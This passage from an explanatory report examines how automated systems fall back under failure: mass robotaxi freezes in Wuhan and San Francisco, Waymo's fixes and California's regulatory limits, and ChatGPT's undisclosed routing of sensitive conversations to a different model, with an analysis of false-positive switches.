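A similar event with a different trigger happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when more than a hundred taxis from Apollo Go, Baidu's driverless service, froze at the same time. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some stopped on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that the suspected failure had triggered safety stops, and that there were minor collisions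 but no injuries.

An internal fault apparently triggered the Wuhan stoppage, while the San Francisco cars were working but stopped because of an outage in the city. In both places, designers had treated stopping as the safe choice for one car and had not prevented a large part of the fleet from stopping in live traffic. Remote workers, the usual backup, do not help in this situation. Missy Cummings, who directs an autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that these workers exist for the moments when the system fails to respond properly, so regulators should require backup capacity for catastrophic failures.

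#### What Waymo changed

Waymo made two technical changes within weeks. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals rise suddenly, so they can act before a backlog forms. The company can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark intersections with fewer requests for confirmation.

The second change reverses the usual direction of graduated operating modes by letting the cars do more on their own when conditions in the city are worse, because the check had itself become a hazard. Inagaki similarly argued for giving the computer more authority when a person cannot respond in time. Waymo has not published figures showing whether cars with fewer checks make more mistakes at dark signals, so the change's effect on safety is unknown.

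At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and described further measures, including more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking urgent problems. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it has per car, or when it would have more capacity. Without that information, outsiders cannot calculate how large an emergency the new measures could handle.

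Waymo cars again stood in gridlocked streets on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for fireworks. The mayor wrote to the state that the manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). If so, the fallback for a stopped car also failed. The city's transport agency apologised for its own failures that evening, so the cars were not the only cause of the chaos.

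Some residents want the whole taxi fleet off the streets during big events. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 that this might serve as a short-term measure, but that hospital staff and night-shift workers still have to travel.

#### How regulators set the limits

In California, a company tells the Department of Motor Vehicles where and under what conditions its self-driving cars can drive (their operational design domain), and the state approves this domain before the cars use it. The company needs a new approval before it expands the area. The state's utilities commission separately reviews the company's plan for keeping passengers safe.

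The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May 2026 for its procedures during major disruptions and approved the revised plan in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, citing the December power cut. In the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff ruled that this objection was outside their review because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for safe operation on public roads. The approval therefore confirms that Waymo has procedures for passengers but is poor evidence of how the fleet would behave in another power cut.

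SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, and to have companies rehearse them with local agencies. A rehearsal would at least test the capacity to deal with many stopped cars at once, which failed in December.

The same fleet has also made the opposite mistake by repeatedly driving into active construction zones, which led California to bar Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in one case a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo then recalled its software over how it handled closed freeway lanes and intersections where officers direct traffic by hand.

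In these cases, the cars should have restricted their operation but did not, because they failed to recognise the closed lanes. A car can request help when it recognises a dark traffic signal and is uncertain about it, but an unrecognised closure does not trigger a request. Making the cars more cautious in general would not have fixed this and could have caused more jams; they needed a better way to detect closures. Until Waymo demonstrates one, the state has imposed its own environmental restriction by removing freeways from the cars' permitted domain.

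### ChatGPT's switch to a different model

OpenAI applied a related idea to conversation. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies. ChatGPT would do this whichever model the user had selected.

OpenAI's system has two modes, the chosen model and a substitute, and it switches to the substitute based on an automatic judgement about the user's words. Unlike a system with graduated operating modes, it does not limit the second model to a smaller set of permitted outputs. OpenAI relied on the substitute's training to make the answer safer, which testers can check only by sampling replies.

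Within weeks, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model many people liked for its warmth, complained after noticing that some replies came from a different model with no on-screen notice. Some objected that ordinary personal or emotional messages had triggered the switch. Nick Turley, who leads ChatGPT at OpenAI, answered that the routing worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

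Disclosing a model switch only when users ask is a poor protection against mode confusion, because people who haven't noticed the switch have no reason to ask. An on-screen notice would be more reliable, but a distressed person might take the switch as a rejection.

Mistaken switches are also likely to outnumber correct ones, even with a good detector. Suppose one message in 2,000 shows acute distress, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, the system would switch correctly 450 times and mistakenly about 10,000 times, or about 22 mistaken switches for each correct one. The routing could still be worthwhile if a mistaken switch only changes the tone of a reply. But nearly everyone who encountered a switch would experience it as an error, and some might move to a service with no such protection, as some families gave up Auto Mode.

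For the same reason, the complaints are weak evidence about whether the routing does more good than harm. People it interrupted needlessly can describe what happened, but people it helped may not know that it did, and people it missed may be in no state to post about it.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, in sensitive conversations, an updated model developed with advice from more than 170 clinicians gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's own standards. The evaluation did not measure how often the routing system switches models unnecessarily, how often it fails to switch when it should, or what happens to users afterwards. OpenAI could learn more by randomly assigning borderline messages, where it is unclear which model would do better, to either model and asking clinicians to judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them.
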